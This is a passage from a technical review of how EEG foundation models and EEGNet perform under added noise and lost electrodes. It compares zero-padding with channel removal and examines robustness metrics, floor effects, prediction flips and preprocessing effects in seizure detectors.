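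The models' scores converge as noise increases, but this doesn't show that the signal is gone, because models with similar weaknesses can all fail at the same noise level. On the High-Gamma movement task at −5 dB, five models scored at or not far above the chance level of 0.25, while BrainOmni scored 0.500. The recordings therefore still contained information that the other five failed to use. BrainOmni stayed above chance on some tasks even at −15 dB.

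All six models ended up at or near chance on sleep staging under white noise, but the noise's spectrum suggests that the signal was not lost. White noise at −5 dB has 3.16 times the recording's power, but only 8% of that noise is in the delta band. If the slow delta waves of deep sleep make up 80% of the recording's power, they would still have about three times the power of the noise in that band, and a simple low-pass filter would bring them out.

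At the same SNR, pink noise is stronger than the slow waves in their frequency band, yet all six models did better under pink noise than under white noise on both sleep datasets. On five-class staging, NeuroRVQ scored about 0.38 under pink noise and 0.20, which is chance level, under white. Pink noise masks faster features of sleep less, which would help with some stages, but a model that still recognised deep sleep under white noise would have scored above chance. More likely, the unfamiliar fast activity in white noise disrupted the models' processing even though the slow waves were still visible.

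To call a task signal-limited, researchers would need a better estimate of how much information can be recovered from the noisy recordings. They could train a model on those recordings, or filter out the noise before running a frozen model. If either approach did much better than the frozen models did on unfiltered recordings, the models would be what limits performance.

### Why BrainOmni resists noise

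Širca and colleagues consider three of the ways BrainOmni differs from the other models: quantization, channel compression, and pretraining on magnetic recordings (MEG).

**Quantization** replaces each internal vector with the nearest entries in a codebook. It works like rounding, so a small disturbance may leave the result unchanged. BrainOmni still quantizes at inference. To test the effect, Širca and colleagues skipped the quantizer and passed the original vectors to the transformer. The average loss at −5 dB rose from 6.3 to 8.4 points, still well below EEGNet's 11.9.

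Skipping the quantizer also raised clean accuracy across all ten datasets from 0.664 to 0.681. The larger loss was therefore measured from a higher score, and accuracy under noise probably changed very little. This rules out quantization at inference as the main cause of the loss, but quantization during training may still have contributed, because the rest of the network had been trained with a quantizer.

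Compression is the most plausible explanation. BrainOmni combines all channels into 16 latent sources before its transformer processes them, and Xiao and colleagues show that each source draws mainly on particular regions of the scalp. Averaging electrodes that carry the same brain signal but independent noise preserves the signal and cancels much of the noise. Averaging four such electrodes improves the SNR by 6 dB, and compressing 64 electrodes into 16 sources would allow about four per source. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring electrodes don't carry identical signals.

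The results for individual datasets partly fit this account. BrainOmni clearly led on several tasks recorded with 62 to 78 channels. Its largest loss among the eight datasets in the average, 13.1 points, was in seizure detection, which used 19 channels. In sleep staging, which used two or four channels, it fell to chance or close to it, as the other models did. But these datasets also differ in their tasks. And when white noise affected only one of the sleep channels, BrainOmni again lost less than the other models, so it may also be good at giving a bad channel less weight.

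If averaging is the cause, the test favours BrainOmni, because averaging best removes noise that is independent in each channel. It would leave most of the interference shared by neighbouring electrodes. But EEGNet also combines electrodes, using learned spatial filters, so averaging alone can't explain the whole difference.

The direct evidence for compression comes only from clean recordings. Xiao and colleagues trained a variant of BrainOmni that keeps the electrodes separate. In one version of the BrainOmni paper, this variant scores higher than the compressed model on one of five datasets (0.805 to 0.787), although Širca and colleagues describe it as less accurate on every dataset. The compressed model leads by less than one point on three others. These small differences are weak evidence about noise.

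The effect of MEG pretraining on robustness to noise is even harder to assess. Xiao and colleagues compared a small BrainOmni model pretrained on EEG alone with one pretrained on both EEG and MEG. Adding MEG raised balanced accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points on three EEG tasks, again without added noise. The second model also saw more data, so even this gain may not be due to MEG itself.

Other differences could also affect robustness to noise. The part of BrainOmni that turns signals into codes stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so training on clean task data could not make that part more sensitive to noise. BrainOmni's developers z-score every channel in each sample, which prevents noise from making the input unusually large. Its wider filter, 0.1–96 Hz, may spread the same noise power over more frequencies. Xiao and colleagues mention adding noise to internal features while training the version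 without compression, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did the same for the standard version. If they did, BrainOmni had already been trained with noise.

The training objective may also affect robustness to noise. Panchavati, Nariai and colleagues (2026) trained *Laya* to predict internal representations of hidden EEG segments. They report that it kept its performance at noise levels where models trained to reconstruct the signal got substantially worse. Laya also compresses the channels with learned queries, a design taken from the earlier model LUNA, and this compression may also contribute to its resilience. BrainOmni learned its compression by reconstructing waveforms, which shows that reconstruction training doesn't always make a model fragile.

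Širca and colleagues conclude that separating the effects of compression and MEG requires matched pretraining runs, which were beyond their computing budget. The small variants that Xiao and colleagues trained are close to what is needed, and testing them under noise would require only fine-tuning and inference. A check that needs less compute is to give the existing models noise that neighbouring electrodes share. If BrainOmni's lead shrank, averaging over channels would probably explain that lead.

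## Missing channels

When an electrode fails completely, the pipeline must either fill in the missing channel or leave it out. Širca and colleagues tried both with the same frozen models. With about half the channels missing, the balanced accuracy of four foundation models fell by 7 to 13 points when the missing channels were filled with zeros, but by only 2 to 5 points when they were left out.

### What the network receives

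A bad channel can reach the network in four forms:

| Channel | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Brain signal plus interference, or interference alone |
| Flat | A constant in the raw recording, which preprocessing can turn into something else |
| Zero-padded | Exact zeros at every time point, in the channel's usual place |
| Absent | Nothing, because the input has one channel fewer |

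A flat channel often doesn't reach the network as zeros. Suppose an electrode comes off and the amplifier records a constant 0 microvolts. If the pipeline re-references the recording to the average of all channels, it subtracts that average from the flat channel, leaving an inverted copy of the average. Z-scoring then scales this copy up to the size of a normal channel. Without re-referencing, z-scoring can scale up the amplifier's faint noise in the same way. Širca and colleagues inserted their zeros after referencing, so their test is closer to a pipeline that detects and blanks a bad channel than to an unnoticed fault.

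A transformer still processes channels that have been filled with zeros. It turns each one-second patch of a blank channel into a vector, which is not zero because it also contains position information and constants learned in training. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the patches, so blank patches leave less weight for those with signal. LaBraM and NeuroRVQ then average the vectors of all patches, including the blank ones, before classifying. If 31 of 64 channels are blank in a four-second trial, 124 of the 256 patches contain no signal. If the blank channels are removed instead, the network processes only the other 132 patches.

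For EEGNet, replacing a missing channel with zeros is almost the same as removing it, because the network computes a learned weighted sum of the channels and a channel of zeros adds almost nothing. EEGNet can still lose accuracy because the sum changes in size, or because the missing channel had been cancelling interference in the others.

### Models that accept a variable set of channels

Širca and colleagues call a model variable-channel if it uses the identity of each channel and can run on a subset of its training channels without retraining or padding. LaBraM and NeuroRVQ meet this definition by using learned vectors for electrode names, and REVE and BrainOmni by using sensor coordinates. Each patch includes its own location, so removing some patches doesn't change the location information of the rest.

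CBraMod computes position from neighbouring patches, so removing a channel would give the remaining channels new neighbours. Its head also concatenates the vectors of all patches, so it needs a fixed number of them. REVE's head does the same, so even when REVE's pretrained part runs on fewer channels, the head still needs values for the missing positions.

SingLEM handles a changing montage by processing each channel separately, and LUNA does so by compressing the channels into a fixed-size representation. *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares both models with REVE and CBraMod.

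Chen and colleagues use a different definition, classing LaBraM and NeuroRVQ as "channel-constrained" because these models rely on a predefined set of electrodes. The two classifications are compatible because a model with a fixed list of electrode names can run without some of them but has no vector for a position outside the list. The Širca definition is relevant when electrodes fail, and the Chen definition when a laboratory switches to a cap with electrode positions that aren't on the list.

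### Losing half the channels at random

In the most severe random test, each channel had a 50% chance of being dropped. This removed 38 of the 78 channels in the High-Gamma movement data, but only 7 of the 19 in the seizure data.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change with zeros | Change with removal | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | 0.693 | −6.8 | −3.2 | 0.625 | 0.661 |
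| LaBraM | 0.651 | −7.7 | −2.0 | 0.574 | 0.631 |
| EEGNet | 0.659 | −8.4 | – | 0.575 | – |
| CBraMod | 0.670 | −10.8 | – | 0.562 | – |
| NeuroRVQ | 0.707 | −11.9 | −4.8 | 0.588 | 0.659 |
| BrainOmni | 0.667 | −12.8 | −2.4 | 0.539 | 0.643 |

*Average balanced accuracy on eight datasets, and change in percentage points, from Širca and colleagues. The accuracies are calculated from their results for each dataset.*

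BrainOmni resisted added noise best but lost the most performance when missing channels were replaced with zeros. BrainOmni, NeuroRVQ and CBraMod all did significantly worse than EEGNet. When the channels were removed instead, BrainOmni had the second-smallest loss of the four models that accept a variable number of channels.

The zero-padded and shortened recordings contain the same brain signals, so missing information can't explain the difference in results between them. The unfamiliar zeros account for 81% of BrainOmni's loss, 74% of LaBraM's, 60% of NeuroRVQ's and 53% of REVE's. The rest of the loss may not all come from missing information, because a model retrained on the remaining channels might use them better.

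The effect is clearest in BrainOmni's results for the visual-stimulus task. Replacing channels with zeros reduced its balanced accuracy from 0.723 to 0.532, close to the chance level of 0.5, while removing the same channels reduced it only to 0.720. On the task with open and closed eyes, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.852 to 0.644 with zeros and to 0.841 with removal.

NeuroRVQ's score fell the most when channels were removed, but it started highest and ended level with REVE. With half their channels missing, both models were about as accurate as EEGNet was with all of its channels.

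Removing missing channels instead of filling them with zeros did not always help. On the eyes task, REVE lost 6.6 points with zeros and 8.7 with removal. Removal helped NeuroRVQ on the High-Gamma movement task, but the model still lost 18.8 points, compared with 35.1 with zeros.

The small average losses may also be partly due to luck. In all four movement and motor-imagery tasks, the random selection kept C3 and C4, the electrodes over the hand areas of the two hemispheres. Removing both could have caused larger losses.

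### Does REVE's pretraining explain its lead with zeros?

REVE's pretraining hid patches and also dropped 10% of the channels. Širca and colleagues say that the other models were not trained with missing channels, and suggest that this difference may be why REVE lost the least under zero-padding.

BrainOmni had the largest loss when missing channels were replaced with zeros, even though its developers dropped a quarter of the channels while training the stage that compresses them. The way channels are dropped in training probably matters. If they are left out of the input, the network is trained on smaller sets of channels but never on blank ones. This would be consistent with BrainOmni's results, which were good when channels were removed and poor when they were set to zero.

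The pretraining explanation fits REVE less well. REVE ranked first when missing channels were replaced with zeros but third of four when they were removed, which is the reverse of the expected order if its pretraining left the dropped channels out. REVE's head may instead limit the damage, because it has separate weights for each channel and doesn't average blank patches with the rest, although CBraMod has a similar head and lost 10.8 points. Pretraining REVE again without channel dropping and comparing the two versions would test the pretraining explanation directly.

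### Losing a whole region

Real faults often affect neighbouring electrodes together, for example when one side of a cap lifts off. Širca and colleagues therefore also blanked or removed the whole task-related region, and blanked the control region.

| Model | Task region, zeros | Task region, removed | Task region, noise at −3 dB | Control region, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | −9.2 | −5.7 | −7.3 | −4.3 |
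| NeuroRVQ | −11.1 | −6.5 | −9.0 | −5.0 |
| REVE | −11.4 | −6.8 | −6.5 | −3.3 |
| BrainOmni | −12.0 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −5.9 |
| EEGNet | −12.4 | – | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| CBraMod | −15.4 | – | −11.3 | −8.2 |

*Average change in balanced accuracy on eight datasets, in percentage points, from Širca and colleagues.*

All four variable-channel models lost more performance when the task region was removed than when about half of all channels were removed at random, so the position of the missing electrodes can matter more than their number. On the High-Gamma movement task, blanking the central electrodes lowered every model's score by between 23.5 and 32.3 points, while blanking the control region lowered it by at most 9.7.

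For every model, replacing the task region's channels with zeros did more harm than leaving them in with noise of twice the signal's power, so a pipeline that zeroes noisy channels may make matters worse. Removing the region was better than leaving the noise in for LaBraM and NeuroRVQ, made almost no difference for REVE, and was slightly worse for BrainOmni. These comparisons apply only to moderate noise. A detached electrode can pick up hum many times stronger than the brain signal, in which case removing the channel would probably be better.

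Neighbouring electrodes can partly compensate for a lost region. In a separate analysis, Širca and colleagues replaced the task region with pure noise of normal amplitude and estimated how much each electrode contributed to the decisions of REVE and NeuroRVQ. On the movement and motor-imagery tasks, the contributions shifted towards motor electrodes next to the region. The analysis covers only correct answers in the most confident quarter of each condition, so it does not show how often neighbouring electrodes help.

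#### When the control region matters more

On PhysioNet motor imagery, all six models lost more accuracy without the control region than without the task region (the motor areas). LaBraM lost 8.3 points without the control region and 2.4 without the task region. On PhysioNet movement, three of the six models (LaBraM, NeuroRVQ and EEGNet) also lost more without the control region. The number of lost channels doesn't explain the difference, since the control region has 15 electrodes and the task region has 17.

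Širca and colleagues attribute the reversal to the eye-movement contamination that may also have affected the pink-noise results. They cite *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Brainwave Foundation Models*, a study of artifacts that differ between the classes of a task. In the PhysioNet experiments, participants make or imagine a movement indicated by a target at the left, right, top or bottom of the screen. If they look towards the target, the forehead electrodes in the control region record the direction of their gaze, which matches the correct class.

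The explanation is plausible, but the test does not isolate it, because the control region also includes electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head, and the brain's response to a target depends on where the target appears. Blanking the forehead and the back of the head separately would show which the models use. Either way, a small drop in performance on these tasks without the motor electrodes is not good evidence of robustness, since the model may not have been relying on the motor areas.

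#### An odd result in sleep staging

On the six-class sleep dataset, which has only two channels, every model fell to the chance level of 0.167 when it lost either channel. The four variable-channel models got the same score whether the frontal channel was blanked or removed.

Lost information is unlikely to explain why all six models scored exactly at chance in every condition, because one channel remained intact and networks such as DeepSleepNet stage sleep from a single channel. A balanced accuracy exactly at chance usually means that a model gives the same answer every time. The same result from six such different models suggests a technical fault or a problem with the input format. On the other sleep dataset, blanking the frontal channel left three of four channels, and the models scored 0.364 to 0.521, well above the chance level of 0.2.

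### How to compare models fairly

Širca and colleagues acknowledge that neither method ranks all six models fairly. Zero-padding penalises variable-channel models because it gives them unfamiliar input that removing the channels would avoid. Removal excludes CBraMod and EEGNet, which need a fixed number of channels, so there is no baseline for comparison.

Loose terminology adds to the problem. *What Robustness Evaluation Is Needed Toward Practical Usage of EEG Decoding Models?* (Wang and Li) reports a "channel removal" test, but its formula multiplies the lost channels by zero, which is zero-padding. The paper tests four supervised networks on four-class motor imagery with 22 channels. Zeroing 10% of the channels, or about two, reduced EEGNet's accuracy from 0.591 to 0.421, and zeroing half reduced it to 0.295, close to the chance level of 0.25. A reader who took this for true removal would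 conclude that the remaining channels held almost no information.

Wang and Li also shuffled the order of the channels, which keeps every signal but puts it in the wrong place. Accuracy fell to between 0.262 and 0.293, slightly below the scores with half the channels blank. These networks can therefore fail almost completely when the input contains all the original information but not in the order they learned.

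One way around the dilemma is to let each model use the best method available to it, as an engineer would in practice. Variable-channel models would run on the remaining channels, and the others would receive zeros. In the random test, this gives 0.661 for REVE, 0.659 for NeuroRVQ, 0.643 for BrainOmni, 0.631 for LaBraM, 0.575 for EEGNet and 0.562 for CBraMod. The comparison favours variable-channel models, but their ability to run on fewer channels is a real advantage in use. This approach assumes that the pipeline detects the fault, which is easy for a flat trace but not for a channel with moderate muscle noise.

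#### Interpolation

A third option is to estimate the lost channel from the others, which is a standard step in cleaning EEG. The usual method, spherical spline interpolation, treats the head as a sphere. At each moment, it fits a smooth surface through the voltages at the working electrodes and reads off the value at the missing position. The result is a weighted sum of the working channels:

x̂ₖ(t) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ(t)

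Here x̂ₖ(t) is the estimate for the lost channel k at time t, and xⱼ(t) is the voltage in working channel j. The weights wₖⱼ depend only on the electrode positions, so they need no training data and stay the same throughout the recording.

Interpolation adds no information, because it estimates missing channels entirely from channels the network already has. But it replaces zeros with a plausible signal and keeps the number of channels unchanged. All six models could therefore receive the same repaired recording, which would make the comparison fair. If unfamiliar zeros cause most of the loss, interpolation should recover much of it, including for CBraMod. Širca and colleagues compared only filling missing channels with zeros and removing them, so their results do not test this prediction.

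Interpolation works best for isolated failures in a dense cap. When a whole region is missing, the nearest working electrodes are far away and the estimate loses spatial detail. The sleep data has only two channels, which is too few for useful interpolation. The network also processes the estimate as a real measurement, so noise in one working electrode can spread to the neighbouring channels interpolated from it. Variable-channel models may gain little from interpolating missing channels rather than removing them.

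### Tests that start with fewer channels

Two other studies vary the number of channels, but the models were probably trained separately for each set. If so, the results show how well a model can learn to work with a small montage, but not what happens when electrodes fail after training.

#### EEG-Arena

Chen and colleagues tested ten foundation models on progressively larger sets of electrodes. The smallest sets covered only the region most relevant to the task, such as the motor areas for motor imagery, and larger sets gradually added the rest of the scalp. They classed six models as channel-constrained (CBraMod, CodeBrain, CSBrain, EEGPT, NeuroRVQ and the small version of ST-EEGFormer) and four as channel-flexible (REVE, LEAD and two sizes of HEAR). The flexible models had higher average scores for most proportions of retained channels.

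Two things suggest that the models were trained separately on each channel set. First, CBraMod's usual head is built for a fixed number of channels, so it can't run on fewer without padding or a new head. Second, the scores jump up and down as channels are added, which would be unlikely with a single trained model. In detecting the brain's response to a target, ST-EEGFormer scored 61.3%, 50.0%, 67.3%, 50.0%, 64.2%, 50.0% and 65.0% on seven successively larger sets. Some training runs probably failed and left the model at chance. On one three-class movement task, CBraMod scored 60.5% with the smallest set, 75.6% with one of the larger sets, and 69.9% with all channels.

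Failed training also makes the comparison between the two groups hard to interpret. On the target-detection task, NeuroRVQ and EEGPT stayed at exactly 50% on multiple sets, including large ones, which pulled down the constrained group's average. NeuroRVQ can learn this kind of task, since it scored 0.838 on the similar visual-stimulus task in the Širca study. But CBraMod, also in the constrained group, reached 77.1% with a large set, ahead of HEAR-large at 70.9% and LEAD at 64.6%. The group averages therefore don't show that a flexible input makes a model more accurate.

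Chen and colleagues list arbitrary channel loss as future work. Their electrode sets always keep the electrodes most relevant to the task, but a real fault may remove them.

#### Sparse caps and single regions

*A Multi-dimensional Framework for Evaluating Generalization in EEG Foundation Models* (Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the channels in two ways. One keeps a fixed number of electrodes over each lobe of the brain, as in a cheap cap with few sensors. The other keeps electrodes from only one region, such as the front of the head, as in a headband. The paper compares the foundation models LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain with supervised networks, including EEGNet.

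Kommineni and colleagues conclude that current foundation models offer limited robustness when few channels are available. They treat scarce channels, along with few labels and few trainable parameters, as limits on adapting a model to a task. This suggests that they adapted the models to each reduced set of channels instead of removing channels after adaptation.

Having few channels does not always put foundation models at a disadvantage. In tests with all available channels, CBraMod scored higher than the best supervised network on two-channel sleep staging (74.6% vs. 71.6%) but lower on 22-channel, four-class motor imagery (56.2% vs. 59.1%).

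#### Electrodes in new positions

*HEAR* (2025), which introduced the HEAR models, tests them on recordings from High-Gamma, a dataset with 128 electrodes, using only electrodes at positions absent from HEAR's pretraining. The model was fine-tuned on labelled High-Gamma examples, so this tests adaptation to new positions rather than sudden channel loss. HEAR beat the other foundation models on all 11 sets of electrodes, but its lead was smaller when fewer channels were available.

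## Reading a loss of accuracy

When zeros replaced about half of the channels, NeuroRVQ lost more accuracy than four of the five other models but remained the second most accurate. It therefore ranks as more robust when models are scored on remaining accuracy than when they are scored on accuracy lost.

### Four scores

Let A₀ be the accuracy on clean recordings, A_θ the accuracy at severity θ, and c the accuracy of guessing.

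| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | A₀ − A_θ | How much did the damage cost this model? |
| Accuracy that remains | A_θ | How accurate is the model on damaged recordings? |
| Share retained | (A_θ − c) / (A₀ − c) | How much of what the model learned survives? |
| Area under the severity curve | Σ (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ)(Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2, divided by the range of θ | How accurate is the model on average over a range of severities? |

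Points lost is ΔM from the formal definition with the sign reversed. On a two-class task, it is the same for a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 as for a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, although the second fall leaves the model at chance.

Accuracy on degraded signals is the most useful score for choosing a model for known conditions, but it depends on both the model's robustness and its accuracy on clean signals. Chen and colleagues report that channel-flexible models have better absolute performance with most sets of electrodes, so part of that lead may already exist when every channel is available.

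The share retained puts tasks with different numbers of classes on one scale, where 1 means no loss and 0 means chance accuracy. On the eight datasets that Širca and colleagues average, guessing would score 0.406. BrainOmni's accuracy fell from 0.667 to 0.604 under white noise at −5 dB, so it retained (0.604 − 0.406) / (0.667 − 0.406), or 76%. The same calculation gives 53% for EEGNet and 30% for REVE.

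| Model | Noise: rank by points lost | Noise: rank by accuracy left | Noise: share retained | Zeros: rank by points lost | Zeros: rank by accuracy left | Zeros: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 1 | 1 | 76% | 6 | 6 | 51% |
| EEGNet | 2 | 2 | 53% | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| LaBraM | 3 | 3 | 49% | 2 | 4 | 68% |
| NeuroRVQ | 5 | 4 | 35% | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| CBraMod | 4 | 6 | 32% | 4 | 5 | 59% |
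| REVE | 6 | 5 | 30% | 1 | 1 | 76% |

*Scores under white noise at −5 dB and with about half the channels set to zero, calculated from the results of Širca and colleagues. Rank 1 is the best.*

All three scores give the same top three models under noise, and the same best and worst models with blank channels. The choice of score affects the middle and lower ranks. CBraMod lost fewer points under noise than NeuroRVQ or REVE, but its accuracy started lower and ended the lowest of the six. With blank channels, NeuroRVQ ranks fifth, second or fourth, depending on the score.

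The area under the curve depends on which severities the researchers test and how far apart they are. If the white-noise curve in the Širca study stops at −5 dB, the result at that level contributes 7% of the area and the result at 5 dB contributes 33%. If the curve continues to −15 dB, the two noisiest levels contribute 44%, so the score depends much more on conditions where most models are near chance. The curve can't include the clean result, because a recording with no added noise has an infinite signal-to-noise ratio. ImageNet-C gives its five severities equal weight, so their spacing doesn't affect the score, but the choice of severities still does.

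The nominal severity may also differ from the actual damage. On the seizure recordings, the random draws at 30% and 50% removed the same seven channels, so every model's curve is flat between those two points.

Different curves can also have the same area. Suppose one model scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50 at three evenly spaced severities, and another scores 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Joining the points with straight lines gives both curves an average height of 0.65, but the first model would be better for mild faults and the second for severe ones.

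### The floor effect

A small loss may simply mean that the clean score was already close to chance. This floor effect is clearest in the working-memory task, where chance is 0.5 and EEGNet scored 0.512 on clean recordings, so falling to chance would lower its score by only 1.2 points.

White noise at −5 dB lowered accuracy on this task by 0.7 points for EEGNet and 6.7 points for CBraMod. CBraMod was still more accurate under noise (0.536, compared with 0.505), even though EEGNet looks almost ten times as robust by points lost. Without noise, CBraMod had scored 0.603, the best of any model.

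Calculating the share retained doesn't solve the problem, because the divisor is very small. EEGNet retained 42% of its above-chance accuracy on the memory task under white noise, 0% under pink noise and 117% with half its channels blank. The scores behind these shares differ by only 1.4 points.

The result therefore depends on the order of the calculation. The shares in the table above come from averaging accuracy over the eight datasets and then dividing. Calculating a share for each dataset and then averaging the eight shares gives 59% for LaBraM and 56% for EEGNet, which reverses their ranking under noise.

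A simple safeguard is to score robustness only where the clean result is clearly above chance. Širca and colleagues excluded BIOT on this basis, but they kept the memory task for all the other models, even though BrainOmni and LaBraM also averaged less than one standard deviation above chance on it.

### When noise improves the score

EEGNet's gain of 9.6 points on seizure detection under white noise comes from recordings of only 14 people. The variation between test folds helps show how reliable this gain is. Each of the ten folds tests the model on a different group of one or two people. EEGNet's clean scores had a standard deviation of 0.155 across folds, the largest for any fully fine-tuned model on any task.

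That spread doesn't by itself show that the gain is due to chance, because it partly reflects that some patients' seizures are easier to detect than others'. This difference cancels out when each fold's noisy score is compared with its own clean score, so the relevant spread is that of the changes. If clean and noisy scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the changes have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

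With no correlation, the standard error of the average change over ten folds would be 6.9 points, so a gain of 9.6 points would be unremarkable. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the gain would be hard to dismiss. Both standard errors are rough because the training sets of the ten folds overlap.

EEGNet also gained 8.9 points under pink noise and 10.9 when white noise at −3 dB affected only the task-related region. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to one lucky noise sample. But all three results come from the same trained models and the same 14 people, so they don't show that noise would help with other patients.

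Such a gain could occur because the model labels more windows as seizures. Suppose it correctly classifies 45% of seizure windows and 97% of non-seizure windows, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71. If noise makes it label more windows as seizures, those figures might become 75% and 85%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The model would be no better at distinguishing the two classes, and lowering its decision threshold on clean recordings might have produced the same result.

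With the seizure data excluded, LaBraM retains a larger share of its accuracy under white noise than EEGNet does (48% versus 42%), and it also loses fewer points.

#### What the significance tests cover

Širca and colleagues compare each model with EEGNet using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two models in each fold, ranks the differences by size, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. Pairing is appropriate because both models are tested on the same people. For the averages, the team pools the folds of all eight datasets, which gives 80 pairs, and corrects for multiple comparisons.

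The 80 pairs are not fully independent, because three of the datasets come from the same 103 people and another two from the same 54. The tests also compare models only with EEGNet, so they don't establish that, for example, CBraMod loses less accuracy under noise than REVE.

For channel loss, the team drew one list of lost channels for each dataset and probability and used it in every fold. A significant difference therefore suggests that the result would hold for other people with the same channels missing, but it doesn't show what would happen if different channels failed.

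### Averages over tasks

An average can look acceptable even when a model has failed completely on one task. Under white noise, LaBraM retained 49% of its above-chance accuracy on average. It retained 79% on PhysioNet motor imagery but only 2% on the High-Gamma movement task, where its accuracy fell from 0.620 to 0.257.

A model that loses little accuracy on average can still lose a lot on a particular task. When zeros replaced half the channels, REVE lost the fewest points on average but the most on seizure detection, where it fell from 0.794 to 0.646. NeuroRVQ, which ranked fifth by average points lost, fell only from 0.783 to 0.759 on that task. This comparison is uncertain because it includes 14 patients, but a hospital choosing a seizure detector should still give it more weight than the average over movement, memory and visual tasks.

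The choice of datasets matters as much as the choice of score. BrainOmni loses an average of 6.3 points under white noise on the eight datasets, but 14.2 when the two sleep datasets are included, and the share it retains falls from 76% to 53%. It still has the smallest loss of the six models, but it no longer looks robust.

Reporting the result for every task, or at least the worst result alongside the average, would reveal such failures. Readers can check these cases because Širca and colleagues publish losses for each dataset.

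### Predictions that flip both ways

Even on a single task, the change in accuracy is a net figure, because signal degradation can make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, examined this in image recognition. They compared the predictions of 44 classifiers on clean images with their predictions on damaged versions of the same images. The damage included 18 synthetic conditions (nine types of corruption at two severities), 54 conditions in which a camera photographed the image on a screen, and 162 in which it photographed a print. Each pair of predictions falls into one of five categories:

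| Category | Clean image | Damaged image | Screen photographs | Print photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | Right | Right | 65.33% | 25.49% |
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong | 24.17% | 64.00% |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | 1.55% | 0.62% |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Same wrong answer | 3.99% | 1.16% |
| Changed error | Wrong | Different wrong answer | 4.96% | 8.73% |

*Average shares over all models and conditions for 473 images, from Wei and colleagues.*

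The loss of accuracy equals harmful flips (right to wrong) minus corrections (wrong to right), or 22.6 points for the screen photographs. The predicted label changed more often, in 30.7% of cases, because the model sometimes replaced one wrong answer with another. Only 6% of the flips between right and wrong were corrections, and only 1% for prints, so the net loss in these tests was a good guide to the number of correct answers lost.

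Flips in both directions are likely to be more common in EEG tasks, where there are fewer classes and clean accuracy is lower. The classifiers in the photograph tests chose among 200 classes and were right on about 90% of the clean images, so they had few errors to correct and little chance of correcting them by luck. If noise reduces a two-class EEG model with an accuracy of 0.60 to random guessing, half of its correct answers become wrong and half of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls by only 10 points, even though half of the predictions have flipped.

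The clean and noisy accuracies alone don't determine how many predictions flipped between right and wrong. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 trials right on clean recordings and 580 right under noise. The noise could have flipped as few as 120 predictions, all from right to wrong, or as many as 720, with 420 correct answers lost and 300 gained. In the largest synthetic test by Wei and colleagues, about 13.9% of predictions flipped. The accuracy for each class alone would have narrowed that figure only to a range 27.6 percentage points wide.

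The number of flips also affects how precisely a test measures the net loss. If h is the share of trials with harmful flips and r the share with corrections, the standard error over N independent trials is √((h + r − (h − r)²)/N). In the example with 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 1.0 point at the first extreme and 2.7 points at the second. EEG trials from one person are not independent, so the real uncertainty would usually be larger.

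Širca and colleagues pair their results by fold, which doesn't separate the two kinds of flip. Counting each kind would only require comparing each frozen model's predictions on the clean and damaged versions of every trial. The counts would show whether EEGNet's gain under noise on the seizure data came from recognising more seizures or raising fewer false alarms.

Matched predictions can also help researchers choose what to test next. Wei and colleagues took the images that a model classified correctly when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right class under 18 synthetic corruptions. In the milder photographic conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. When they ranked the images by the model's confidence on the clean version instead, the lowest 20% accounted for 58% and 36%.

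The method needed each image's own synthetic results. With those of another image from the same class, its ranking was only slightly better than chance. The method also stopped working in the harshest print conditions, where the models misclassified 96% of the images they had classified correctly when clean.

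## Preprocessing, encoder and readout as sources of fragility

How much performance a model loses on damaged recordings depends on preprocessing and the readout as well as the pretrained encoder. Filtering, referencing and normalization change a recording before the encoder receives it, and the readout combines the encoder's features into a prediction. Some of the largest losses measured so far start in preprocessing. Širca and colleagues reason that, because they trained their models only on clean data, any loss under damage "reflects the fragility of learned representations", but this leaves out the effects of preprocessing and the readout.

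### Four seizure detectors with different preprocessing

The clearest evidence on preprocessing comes from RobustSeiz (September 2026), in which Mohammadi and Zarei tested four complete seizure detectors, none of them a foundation model. They applied 36 perturbations before each detector's own preprocessing. Seventeen simulate recording conditions such as poor contacts or unusual filter settings, 13 add noise and artifacts or apply a notch filter, and six are adversarial.

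The eight valid pairs of detector and dataset gave 288 results. Mohammadi and Zarei counted a result as materially worse if F1 fell by at least 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval for the change, estimated by resampling patients, lay entirely below zero. By this rule, 89 results were materially worse: 34 of 136 for recording conditions, 23 of 104 for noise and artifacts, and 32 of 48 for adversarial changes.

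| Detector | Own preprocessing | Clean F1 | Slow electrode noise (200 µV) | Drift at 0.2 Hz | Mains hum | Extra 1–40 Hz filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet | None | 0.71 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| SeizureTransformer | Z-score, then 0.5–120 Hz and notch filters | 0.62 | −0.52 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| EEGNet | 0.5–40 Hz filter, then z-score | 0.57 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
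| EEGWaveNet | 64 Hz low-pass filter | 0.36 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

*Change in F1 on the Temple recordings, from Mohammadi and Zarei.*

Many of these weaknesses follow from a missing filter. EEGWaveNet is the only one of the three filtered detectors without a high-pass filter, and slow drift harmed it most. EventNet has neither a notch nor a low-pass filter, and strong mains hum reduced its sensitivity (the share of seizures it found) from 0.64 to 0.49.

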